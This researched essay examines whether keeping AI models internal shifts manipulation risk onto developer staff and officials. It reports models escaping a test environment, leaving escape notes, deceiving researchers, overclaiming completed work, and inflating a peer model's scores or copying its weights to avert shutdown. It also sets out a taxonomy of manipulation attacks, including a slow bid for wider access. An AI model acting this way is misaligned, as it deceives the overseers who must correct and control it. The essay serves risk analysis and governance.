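# Internal-only AI deployment and the manipulation of developer staff, executives and officials

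## What it means to keep a model inside a developer or government

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build large AI models that write text and software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most people use these models through products such as chatbots and coding assistants. The companies' own staff use new models to write code, summarise experiments and draft plans, sometimes for months before any customer can. The companies never release some models externally, and they provide others only to a short list of outside firms and government agencies.

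Keeping a model inside a developer or government prevents it from misleading the public directly and stops fraudsters and propagandists from using it. The few remaining users can include researchers who judge whether the next model is safe, executives who decide what to sell, and officials who set rules for everyone else. These are high-leverage users, meaning that their decisions affect many other people. Limiting access may reduce the harm from manipulation, or it may move the harm to people whose decisions matter more and whom outsiders cannot observe.

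### From internal use to public release

In internal-only deployment, the organisation that built a model is the only one that uses it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines the term similarly. Restricted access is release to a short list of approved outside users, such as agencies or selected firms. Public release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. A ministry that licenses a company's unreleased model therefore has restricted access, while a ministry that trains its own model and keeps it to itself is deploying it internally. Legal definitions of deployment vary in how they separate these categories.

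A single model can pass through all of these stages. Stix and colleagues point out that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before customers did. With GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI added a step between internal use and broad release. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model went first to customers in the company's Daybreak programme, with broad availability to follow.

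Anthropic moved more slowly with Claude Mythos. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected firms, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) defended the decision in *Claude Mythos*. He argued that if Anthropic had sold the model to anyone with a credit card, attackers would have gained unpatched flaws in every major operating system and browser. This is an excellent, concrete reason to restrict access, but it leaves open whether a model could manipulate the people who still have access to it.

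By November 2026 two of the stages were running at the same time. In a statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic described Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that Anthropic has verified. Before either went on sale, agents running an earlier version had moved a critical production service from one programming language to another.

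### How the inside version can differ

A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, may be identical inside and outside the company, but the safeguards around them often differ. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters. Researchers also work with helpful-only models, which lack the usual refusal training, because they need to find out what a model can do without those restrictions. Such a model will draft a pressure campaign against a colleague if an employee asks for one. It is less clear whether it is also more likely to mislead the employee. Stix and colleagues describe the training of public models as aiming for honesty as well as harmlessness, so a model without this training could fabricate information more readily, but that is a guess about any particular model.

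Model versions without guardrails have caused trouble outside their developer. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* covers OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that unguarded versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a stronger unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts AI tools, and it also hosted the answers to the test.

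Filters can also vary between groups of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for Anthropic's contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Nobody could have discovered this by examining the public product.

An internal model may also have much wider access to the company's systems and information. Stix and colleagues distinguish permission to read (code, research results, details of the safety mechanisms), permission to write, and permission to execute, which would let a model change the company's code without a person approving each step. They wrote in April 2025 that no public evidence showed which of these permissions developers grant. A little evidence has appeared since then. According to Transformer, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80 per cent of the company's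 internal code. Permission to read may matter most for influencing people. A model that can read a company's internal documents could fit an argument to what a particular team already believes, whereas a public chatbot usually has only what the user gives it.

Employees may also be able to influence a model's behavior. Stix and colleagues imagine one who rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, so that the model always acts in that employee's interest. As a loosely related real case, they cite reports that xAI's Grok 3 at one point had an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Colleagues who relied on a model altered this way by one employee would mistake that person's bias for the model's own assessment of the evidence.

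Staff also come to depend on an internal model through habit, because the same few hundred or few thousand people use it every day for work they care about. When OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model that had published benchmark results against instructions, an employee who posts as Roon called it a "well loved system" and acknowledged that its absence slowed the company's work, in remarks that Transformer reprinted. Executives also form this habit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has described his routine as thinking with AI and working with his colleagues, which Stix et al. cite as a sign of use at the highest levels.

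Internal use is not laxer in every respect. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced monitoring for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that serves ends the developers and users did not intend) wherever outside customers let the model operate tools. It added that this "parallels our internal setup", which suggests that staff use was monitored this way first. A developer also knows who its employees are and can withdraw a model from them overnight, which would be much harder to do with millions of paying customers. OpenAI withdrew Roon's favourite model this way, then improved its safeguards and returned it to internal use.

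### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fair or unfair. Suppose an engineer asks a model which of two experiments should get the remaining budget. If the model sets out the costs and the earlier results, and she checks them and changes her mind, it has persuaded her fairly, as any good colleague would.

Manipulation means steering someone in ways that bypass their judgement, by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses. For example, a model with a stake in an early launch could leave a failed safety test out of its summary, and a manager with ten minutes to spare could then approve a launch he would otherwise have stopped.

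Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a chief executive asks for a frank opinion of her plan to release a product early, a sycophantic model might praise the plan warmly and suggest only two small edits.

Training that rewards answers people like is enough to make a model sycophantic, even if it has no hidden goal, and sycophancy may harm a decision as much as scheming would. The output alone seldom shows which has occurred. A summary could omit a safety test because the model has a concealed aim, because it picked up that the manager hoped for good news, or because it made a mistake in summarising a long file. Flattery and honest-looking summaries are therefore both weak evidence of whether a model is scheming.

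### Model 2 and GPT-6.1 Astra

Two cases from the second half of 2026 show how differently a model can end up on the inside.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) disclosed an unreleased model, called only Model 2, and described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model the company then offered to outsiders. Staff use both models "heavily" for coding, data generation and longer tasks that the models carry out on their own, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

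The size of Model 2's lead in capability depends on the measure. On a composite index of general ability, it led by only 1.5 points, which *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) estimates is about a month of progress. The gap was wider on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for the earlier Mythos Preview. thezvi guesses that Anthropic did not bother to give Model 2 a full range of general skills. If so, the model is strongest at the work for which staff would rely on it.

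Accounts conflict on why Anthropic did not release Model 2. *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, presents it as too powerful to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release and that Model 2 is one of them. Anthropic's explanation better fits Model 2's modest lead on the general index, though thezvi is right that danger, or a wish not to speed up competitors, could also have played a part.

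Xataka reports that Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it had no plans to release it. Anthropic did assess the model before approving internal use and did not find it worse aligned than Mythos 5. How reassuring this is depends on how much the omitted tests would have added.

Model 2 still appears to be unreleased as of December 2026. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but NDTV Profit does not link either to Model 2. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that at the end of November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from that month to January 2027 to strengthen security and alignment standards first. The delay does not cover the models that staff already use.

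OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but called off the launch in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model disregarded instructions in internal testing, acted beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account from the New York Times, in which the model fell short of safety standards.

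OpenAI's own wording was milder. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". Both versions agree at least that the model gave unreliable accounts of its own work. Before a launch, the people who receive those accounts are mostly employees and testers. The public reports do not establish that the model had a lasting aim of its own, or that it talked anyone at OpenAI into a bad decision. Staff evidently noticed the problem, which counts in favour of a period of internal use before release.

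OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. By then, Bloomberg reports, it had also resumed training its most capable systems after a brief pause, with the models cut off from the internet. The release of GPT-6.1 Astra remains cancelled. Cancelling a release does not by itself end internal use, and Bloomberg does not report what became of the model inside the company.

### How internal use became a matter for governance

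Until early 2025, most safety policies at AI companies centred on tests before public launch. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, criticised this approach in January of that year. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing before sale makes sense for products such as cars, which mainly endanger the buyer, but that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while still in its developer's hands: thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals nobody intended. In that last case, METR wrote, it might sabotage further research, copy itself out of the company's control and "gather human supporters via persuasion or coercion". A test that follows months of internal use comes too late to prevent such harm during those months.

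METR wanted developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to keep testing before launch as well. It also wanted them to monitor internal use and publish how they manage its risks, and it called for stronger protection for whistleblowers. METR acknowledged that keeping a model secret gives some security, which supports the case for restricting access.

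Three months later, Stix and colleagues made this complaint the subject of the Apollo report. They argued that developers have economic reasons to keep their best models internal. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may earn its developer more by speeding up the next model than by serving customers, and rivals can learn less from a model that isn't sold. They also argued that developers have less incentive to make a model safe when no customer will see it fail.

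From there they developed two scenarios. In one, a model that covertly pursues its own goals takes over more and more of the research that shapes its successors. In the other, a small group with sole use of a very capable model gathers enough power unnoticed to threaten democratic institutions. They proposed checks for covert behaviour before internal use, rules on which staff may use a model and for what, two internal oversight bodies, disclosure to selected government agencies, and joint emergency plans. They acknowledged that much of this was speculative because companies published so little about their internal practices.

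Both documents cover manipulation of staff only briefly. METR covers it in half a sentence. Stix and colleagues mention a model that gives a company's leadership misleading strategic advice, but only in a footnote listing threats they consider important but leave out of scope.

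## How the decisions of a few insiders weigh against those of many public users

Keeping a model inside a company may reduce the harm from manipulation, or it may only move the harm to more influential people. One way to judge which is to estimate the expected harm among the public and among the company's staff. For each group, this is the number of users multiplied by the chance that the model harmfully steers a given user in a year and by the average harm when it does. Steering here includes sycophancy as well as deliberate manipulation.

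A public release exposes the public and also the developer's staff, who keep using the model after launch. Internal-only deployment exposes the staff alone.

In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe by manipulating an AI company's employees, so even a modest chance that it tries and succeeds deserves serious attention. That seems right, but any small probability can look alarming if the imagined harm is large enough. Estimating both the probability and the harm shows which assumptions determine the conclusion.

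### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Group | Users | Yearly chance per user | Average harm | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 unit | 1,000 units |
| Insiders | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 units | 500 units |

The insiders have a higher chance of being steered because they use the model all day, and a higher average harm because their decisions affect other people. Releasing the model produces 1,500 units of expected harm a year, while keeping it inside produces 500, or two-thirds less. Keeping it inside would cause more expected harm than release only if secrecy more than tripled the insiders' chance of being steered.

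If the average harm from steering an insider is 1,000 units, the insiders' expected harm rises to 5,000 and the total under release to 6,000. Secrecy then needs to raise the insiders' chance of being steered by only a little over 20 per cent to make restriction worse than release.

The break-even point is the total harm under release divided by the insiders' part of it, which is 3 in the first case (1,500 ÷ 500) and 1.2 in the second (6,000 ÷ 5,000). When more of the harm under release comes through insiders, a smaller increase in their risk from secrecy is enough to outweigh the benefit of protecting the public.

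Real figures exist for only some of these inputs. The public may be much larger than in the example, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million. With that many people, the public's expected harm would be 7,000 units, and the insiders' chance would have to rise fifteenfold before restriction did more harm than release.

The closest measurement of the public's chance of being steered comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The paper used a model to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. About one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had actually come to believe something distorted.

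These rates are per conversation, but the sum uses a rate per person per year. Someone with hundreds of conversations a year could face a much higher chance than 1 in 100,000, although the cases may cluster among a few vulnerable people and many may do little damage. The study also gives some reason to doubt that the chance is higher for insiders. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which is closer to what a developer's staff do. However, the most common problem was a model endorsing what a user already believed, and a study of consumer chats doesn't measure how often a model gives bad strategic advice to an executive.

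Estimates of the harm from manipulated insiders are mostly guesswork. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models and how senior they are. This would provide the number of insiders and a rough idea of the harm per mistake, but not the chance that an insider is manipulated into making one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have a limited understanding of how AI manipulation works, and ethical concerns make it hard to test in realistic settings.

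### Share of the risk and level of the risk

Restriction always raises the insiders' share of the risk. In the first example, they account for a third of the expected harm under release and all of it under internal-only deployment, even though their risk is 500 units in both cases. Restriction therefore concentrates the risk on people with a lot of influence, but this alone doesn't make them any more likely to make a bad decision.

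The level rises only if restriction weakens the safeguards inside the company, makes problems harder to detect, or exposes staff to a faulty model for longer.

Stix and colleagues point out that safeguards often reduce a model's capability, so a company may feel pressure to loosen them for its own staff. Researchers would probably use helpful-only models whether or not the company also sold a filtered version, so keeping a model internal doesn't create that risk. It does add risk when the company skips a test because it has no launch planned, as Anthropic reportedly did with some of its tests on Model 2.

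Problems could be harder to detect because outsiders never see the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists signals that only a public release generates: user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. How much these signals would add to a developer's own monitoring is a separate empirical question.

Keeping a model internal for longer can also increase the risk. Staff would use the model after a public release too, so the extra risk comes from any additional months in which they rely on it with a fault that a release would have prompted the company to fix. Stix and colleagues think companies may keep some models internal for as long as they use them. There may be little internal pressure to withdraw a useful model. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that its staff experienced an average fourfold productivity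 gain from Mythos Preview.

### When staff make the same mistake

The sum treats each person's mistake as a separate event, but staff who consult the same model can make the same mistake at the same time. In the example, the model misleads an average of five insiders a year. If those five work in different teams, their colleagues have a good chance of noticing. The average would be the same if the model misled nobody for 999 years and then misled all 5,000 people in one year, but then the colleagues who might have noticed would be misled too.

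*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of a group's decisions even when it is more accurate than the alternatives for each member alone. The paper considers cases such as employers screening job applicants, so the result doesn't transfer directly to colleagues in one company. But it does mean that a model's accuracy for each employee is not enough to show that it improves the company's decisions.

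*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) offers some evidence about the size of the effect, using data from the Good Judgment Project, a large study of human forecasters. Forecasters who had received the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs on different teams. This suggests that reading the same information matters more than learning the same method. The increase is modest, perhaps because team members still had to make their own forecasts. Employees who simply accept a model's summary could share errors more often.

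Some evidence also counts against the worry. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to models from three rival companies and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Spiro then tested whether people on the forecasting site Metaculus had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. On 179 questions that were open at the time, the crowd's forecasts did move towards the models' answers, but this was because both were converging on what actually happened. After accounting for that, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models.

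This is weak reassurance about a developer's staff. Spiro estimates that the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The second reading of the crowd's forecasts came from as early as February 2023, when few people had built their work around a chatbot. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to them. An engineer in 2026 may be using a model that is better than she is at much of her job, which would give her more reason to defer.

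Researchers have also worried that relying on one model will make their methods more alike. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) notes that nobody had directly tested this for AI agents that carry out whole studies, and tests it. Its subtitle calls the agents "methodologically diverse" but "interpretively vulnerable". If that holds more widely, a company's staff could run varied experiments and still all misread the results in the same way.

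### Later models and rare decisions

A yearly sum also omits the influence of insiders who decide what the public will use next year. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because companies use their best models to design and train the ones they later sell. The practice is growing quickly. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power that went to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold over six months. It also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

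One risk Anthropic assesses is that a model poisons the training data of future models. A model could achieve the same result by manipulating a person, without touching any data. Suppose it persuades a researcher to drop a test, and this makes the next public model twice as likely to mislead its users. With the invented figures, that decision adds 1,000 units of harm a year. The average harm per insider mistake would be 100 units if one in ten mistakes had this effect and the rest did no harm, as in the first version of the example, and 1,000 units if every mistake had it, as in the second.

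An internal model can therefore harm the public even if the public never uses it. But the researcher would probably have consulted the same model even if the company had also released it, so the argument is about how much harm insiders' mistakes can do. It is a reason not to keep a model internal only if secrecy makes those mistakes more likely or harder to correct. Later testing might catch the problem before the next launch, and a model that helps researchers find faults will make its successors safer.

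Averages also hide how unequal the decisions are. Most employees at a developer can't cause a disaster by accepting bad advice. Suppose a mistake by 50 of the 5,000 insiders does 9,000 units of harm, while a mistake by anyone else does 10. The average is still about 100. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of steering each insider into a mistake in a given year, the expected total is still about 500 units, but the 50 account for 450 of them. The model would steer one of the 50 only about once in 20 years, so a company could see only trivial mistakes for a decade and learn almost nothing about the size of its main risk.

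The average would also be misleading if those 50 people were easier or harder for a model to steer than everyone else. A chief executive may have advisers who challenge what she reads, or may have less time than others to check it. If the 50 people's chance of being steered were half the average, the total would fall by 225 units, and if it were double the average, the total would rise by 450.

### Training, approvals and powerful people outside

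Defenders of restriction can fairly reply that a company knows its insiders and can train and observe them. A course that halved the insiders' chance of being manipulated would cut the expected harm from 500 units to 250, and the company would need to teach only 5,000 people. It is less certain that expertise protects people from a persuasive model.

Observation has limits too. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, write that the risks from human insiders remain hard to understand and manage despite decades of effort. Someone misled by a model may be even harder to spot than a disloyal employee, since the employees Dassanayake and colleagues describe come to advocate for a model in good faith and would have nothing to hide. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* suggests treating the model itself as a potential insider threat in high-stakes settings. A company can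 then monitor what the model writes as well as what its staff do, which is easier with a few thousand known users than with the public.

Organisations also require several people to approve important decisions. *Risk of AI Abuse by Corporate Insiders Presents Challenges for Compliance Departments* (2024), a note by the law firm Debevoise, recommends that a second person check any proposed change to a company's AI systems, because this catches honest errors as well as improper changes. The case for such checks is strong when the people involved reach their views separately.

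*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows how much depends on whether reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose five reviewers each wrongly approve a quarter of bad proposals, and all five must agree. If their errors are independent, a bad proposal gets through with probability 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. As their errors become perfectly correlated, the probability approaches 1 in 4, the same as with a single reviewer.

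Li and Hai then measured the correlation among AI reviewers, using 28 models and four kinds of task. Repeated runs of one model were almost perfectly correlated (median 1.00), while open-weight models from different families averaged around 0.6. A second opinion from another company's model therefore helps, but less than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

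These results are about models, and human reviewers bring their own knowledge. The reply about approvals holds up well if at least one reviewer reads the original test results before seeing the model's summary. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) proposes a decision procedure based on this kind of independence, in which a choice becomes final when the person and the machine have separately reached the same answer. If five managers read the same model's summary and sign the same form, the company has something closer to one approval than five.

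Powerful people use public models too. Sharma and colleagues note that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to help write speeches. A public release also reaches ministers, judges and the heads of other companies, so the harm from steering a user probably varies across the public. If 10,000 of the 100 million users hold such positions, and both their chance of being steered and the resulting harm match those of the developer's staff, they would add 1,000 units to the harm from release and bring the total to about 2,500. Secrecy would then have to make insiders five times as likely to be steered, instead of three times, to cancel the benefit of restriction.

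This seems the best of the three replies, though it depends on how heavily those people rely on the model. If their chance were 1 in 100,000, like everyone else's, they would add just 10 units. The reply also supports internal-only deployment more than restricted access. A developer that withheld the model from the public but gave it to those same 10,000 people would still face 1,500 units of expected harm, 1,000 of them from users outside the company.

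## How a model can steer the people who work with it

Suppose a company has trained a new model, and its executives must decide whether to launch it on Monday or hold it back for six more weeks of testing. The test results run to 300 pages, so the company's current model, which staff use every day, drafts a two-page summary for the executives to read instead. The new model did well on most tests, but in 6 of 200 long tasks it claimed to have finished work it had not done.

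A summary written by a model could steer the staff, executives or officials who read it even if nobody intends it to, because the model may confirm what they already hope or leave out something important. The model could also have an aim of its own, or an employee could be using it to get a particular result.

### Agreeing with what the executives hope

A hint of what the reader wants is enough to make a model sycophantic. An internal model may have many such hints, because the launch date is in the company calendar and the chief executive's messages show how much depends on it. The draft might call the six failures "rare" and place them after the good news. Every sentence could be true, and the executives might still keep a launch date they would otherwise have moved.

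The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

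Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. If, among the answers the model would have given before training, those that endorse a user's false belief earn more reward than those that correct it, training makes endorsement more common. The increase also depends on how undecided the model was. If training doubles the ratio of endorsing answers to correcting ones, a model that endorsed a false belief half the time will endorse it 67 per cent of the time, but one that endorsed it 2 per cent of the time will do so only about 4 per cent of the time. Whether to launch on Monday is a matter of judgement, so a model is probably more undecided about it than about an arithmetic problem, and more open to this effect.

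Approval training may not be the main cause of sycophancy, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three openly documented models. Most of it was present before the preference stage, once the models had learned from general text and then from example answers to instructions. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, one model scored 71 per cent after the first stage, 92 after the second and 92 at the end. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

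The two papers are compatible, since Shapira and colleagues describe how training amplifies a tendency the model already has. Yang and colleagues studied small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the share of sycophancy that comes from preference training could differ in the largest models. If their result holds for those too, an internal version that skips preference training would be almost as sycophantic as the finished product.

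A chatbot that agrees with its user can mislead even a careful one. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) imagine a person who updates her beliefs perfectly but doesn't know that a chatbot is choosing examples to fit her hypothesis, so she takes each example as independent confirmation. In their model, if 30 per cent of such people start with the right hypothesis, about 30 per cent will still hold it after any number of conversations, but each person, whether right or wrong, will have become more confident.

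In one experiment, 557 people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot then gave them further examples over three rounds. When the examples came from a random list, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. With OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9 per cent did, which was no better than with a version told to confirm people's guesses. Ordinary GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions did.

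A researcher with a favoured hypothesis is in a similar position if she asks a model which experiments support it. But she has real data, colleagues and more time than the five minutes a typical participant spent, so the effect on her could be much smaller. Random examples also worked better than examples chosen to contradict the participant's guess (14.1 per cent). This suggests that a summary written without knowledge of the preferred launch date would help the executives more than one written to argue against that date.

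Sycophancy is a poor way to steer a group whose members disagree. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* also cites a study in which 11 models affirmed, in 48 per cent of cases, whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. If the head of sales and the head of safety each ask for a summary, they may receive different ones, and comparing them would expose the problem. This check fails when everyone wants to launch on Monday, because their summaries will not differ.

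### Leaving out what matters

Selective reporting requires only that the model control the summary and that the reader have no time to check it. The model doesn't need to know what anyone wants. The draft omits the six failures, or mentions them in a paragraph on limitations, in words that wouldn't draw attention. The executives then release the model without knowing they are taking a risk, and don't order the tests that might have measured it.

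*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this behaviour in detail. It draws on one researcher's work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long, difficult tasks, the models often skipped the harder parts, claimed to have finished, and mentioned the gap inconspicuously or not at all. The researcher saw no sign of intentional sabotage or a coherent hidden goal, and mostly blames training that rewards work for looking successful when its real quality is hard to check.

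This is one person's experience of unusually hard tasks, but wider tests show the same pattern. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined eight models on 100 research tasks and counted 625 cases of overclaiming and 498 of omitted limitations. If each model attempted each task once, limitations were missing from about three attempts in five. The paper also counted 312 cases of fabricated methods or citations, but invented results were much rarer, at 125 cases. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), however, cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80 per cent of the cases inspected.

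*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found better behaviour in two case studies. The researchers read the agents' raw output and all their code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five.

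Checking therefore works in some conditions. The agent in charge could inspect and rerun code, but Redwood's researcher found AI reviewers less reliable on tasks that are harder to check. Write-ups sometimes convinced a reviewer that work was complete even when the reviewer had been told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Some automated reviewers may also make omission worse. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that audits found them penalising statements that were critical or flagged risks. A company that used such a reviewer to choose between drafts could select the one that omits the six failures.

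A direct question often works better. When the researcher asked whether a model had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. An executive who asks "Which tests did the successor fail?" might therefore learn about the six cases, but she first has to suspect that something is missing.

The essay, from April 2026, gives a 70 per cent chance that this kind of misbehaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, and predicts that it will last longest on questions where even experts disagree. Experts often disagree about whether a new model is safe enough to release.

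### Manipulation by a misaligned model

The third route requires much more of the model. It must have an aim its developers did not intend, understand who makes the decision, and influence that person without being noticed. In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues called this a manipulation attack, meaning an attempt to sway employees towards outcomes that benefit the model but harm the employees or their company. They divide the methods into incentives, persuasion and deception, each with two forms.

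| Method | What the model does | In the release summary or the conversations around it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive: inducement | Offers a reward | Promises a manager future help if she backs the launch |
| Incentive: coercion | Threatens harm | Hints that it could reveal something damaging about her |
| Persuasion: rational | Gives reasons that appear valid | Makes a well-argued case for launching on Monday |
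| Persuasion: non-rational | Exploits emotion, social pressure or habits of thought | Plays up the fear that a competitor will launch first |
| Deception: explicit | Makes a false claim | Reports that the successor passed every test |
| Deception: implicit | Withholds contrary evidence | Leaves out the six failures |

Dassanayake and colleagues include rational persuasion among the attacks, although a good argument doesn't bypass anyone's judgement and so isn't manipulation in the usual sense. They include it because they define an attack by whom it benefits and harms. A misaligned model could choose sound arguments that serve its aim, and the person reading them would see only good advice.

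The model's later behaviour might show whether it left out the six failures on purpose, which the summary alone would not reveal. A careless model should omit different things from one draft to another, and it will often disclose them when asked directly. A model that was hiding the failures would have a reason to leave them out of every draft and to answer falsely when asked about them.

An attack could be a single threat or bribe, or it could take months. In the slower version, a model that helps with safety research earns trust through useful work, then requests wider access, which it presents as necessary for the next advance. Each request seems reasonable, and the researchers who support it believe they are advancing safety.

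#### Would a misaligned model try?

Dassanayake and colleagues make three claims. The first is that a misaligned model would be likely to attempt manipulation. They argue that people are often the weakest point in a security system, and that an internal model talks to staff at every level of the company. Models have also deceived people strategically in tests, including simulations of blackmail. In one experiment they cite, models trained on user feedback learned to identify vulnerable users and encourage them in harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with everyone else.

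All of this matters only if the model has an unintended aim. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had no coherent goals that would lead it to sabotage the company's work. Redwood's researcher, who was much more critical of the same model, didn't see such goals either. These judgements concern one generation of models. Axios reports that in August Anthropic raised its general estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

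Some test evidence may reflect how researchers wrote the prompts. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes Google DeepMind's work on earlier experiments in which models schemed to avoid shutdown. The prompts had stressed the importance of achieving the model's goal, and the scheming almost disappeared without that language.

A second study that Kahn reports is harder to dismiss and closer to the release summary. Researchers at two Californian universities asked seven models to assess another model at a fictional AI company, or to manage its files. Doing this faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompts did not stress any goal or ask the models to protect each other, but all seven sometimes did. Some inflated the other model's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking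 wrong answers as correct.

The researchers don't know why. The models may have been playing a role, copying patterns from their training data or applying an overly broad idea of harm. Whatever the cause, a biased assessment could mislead the people relying on it. In the release example, even the direction of the bias is uncertain. A model that protects other models might flatter its successor, while one that protects itself might disparage its replacement, so the executives couldn't correct the summary by assuming it was too favourable.

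The study also makes people seem a less obvious target. The models often changed configuration files or copied the other model's weights, which required no persuasion. For a model with permission to change the company's code, altering the test results might be easier than talking an executive into ignoring them.

#### Would it succeed?

The second claim is that such attacks would probably succeed unless companies added new defences. Dassanayake and colleagues point to experiments in which models persuaded people about as well as humans did, or better, and to signs that larger models persuade better. A model doesn't tire, can talk to many employees at once, and may learn personal details that help it adapt its approach. The companies are under intense competitive pressure, and much of their work is so technical that few people can check it.

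These observations fall far short of proving the conclusion. The authors themselves thought that the models of mid-2025 probably could not carry out a sophisticated attack. They also noted that nobody had tested whether a model could pursue a misaligned goal by manipulating people in a realistic workplace. Someone who changes her mind in a persuasion experiment usually risks nothing, whereas an employee who helps a model escape risks her career and perhaps prosecution.

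A distorted release summary requires much less of its readers, because nobody has to break a rule and the executives may already want to launch. The claim is therefore more convincing for small changes to decisions people were close to making anyway than for bribery or blackmail.

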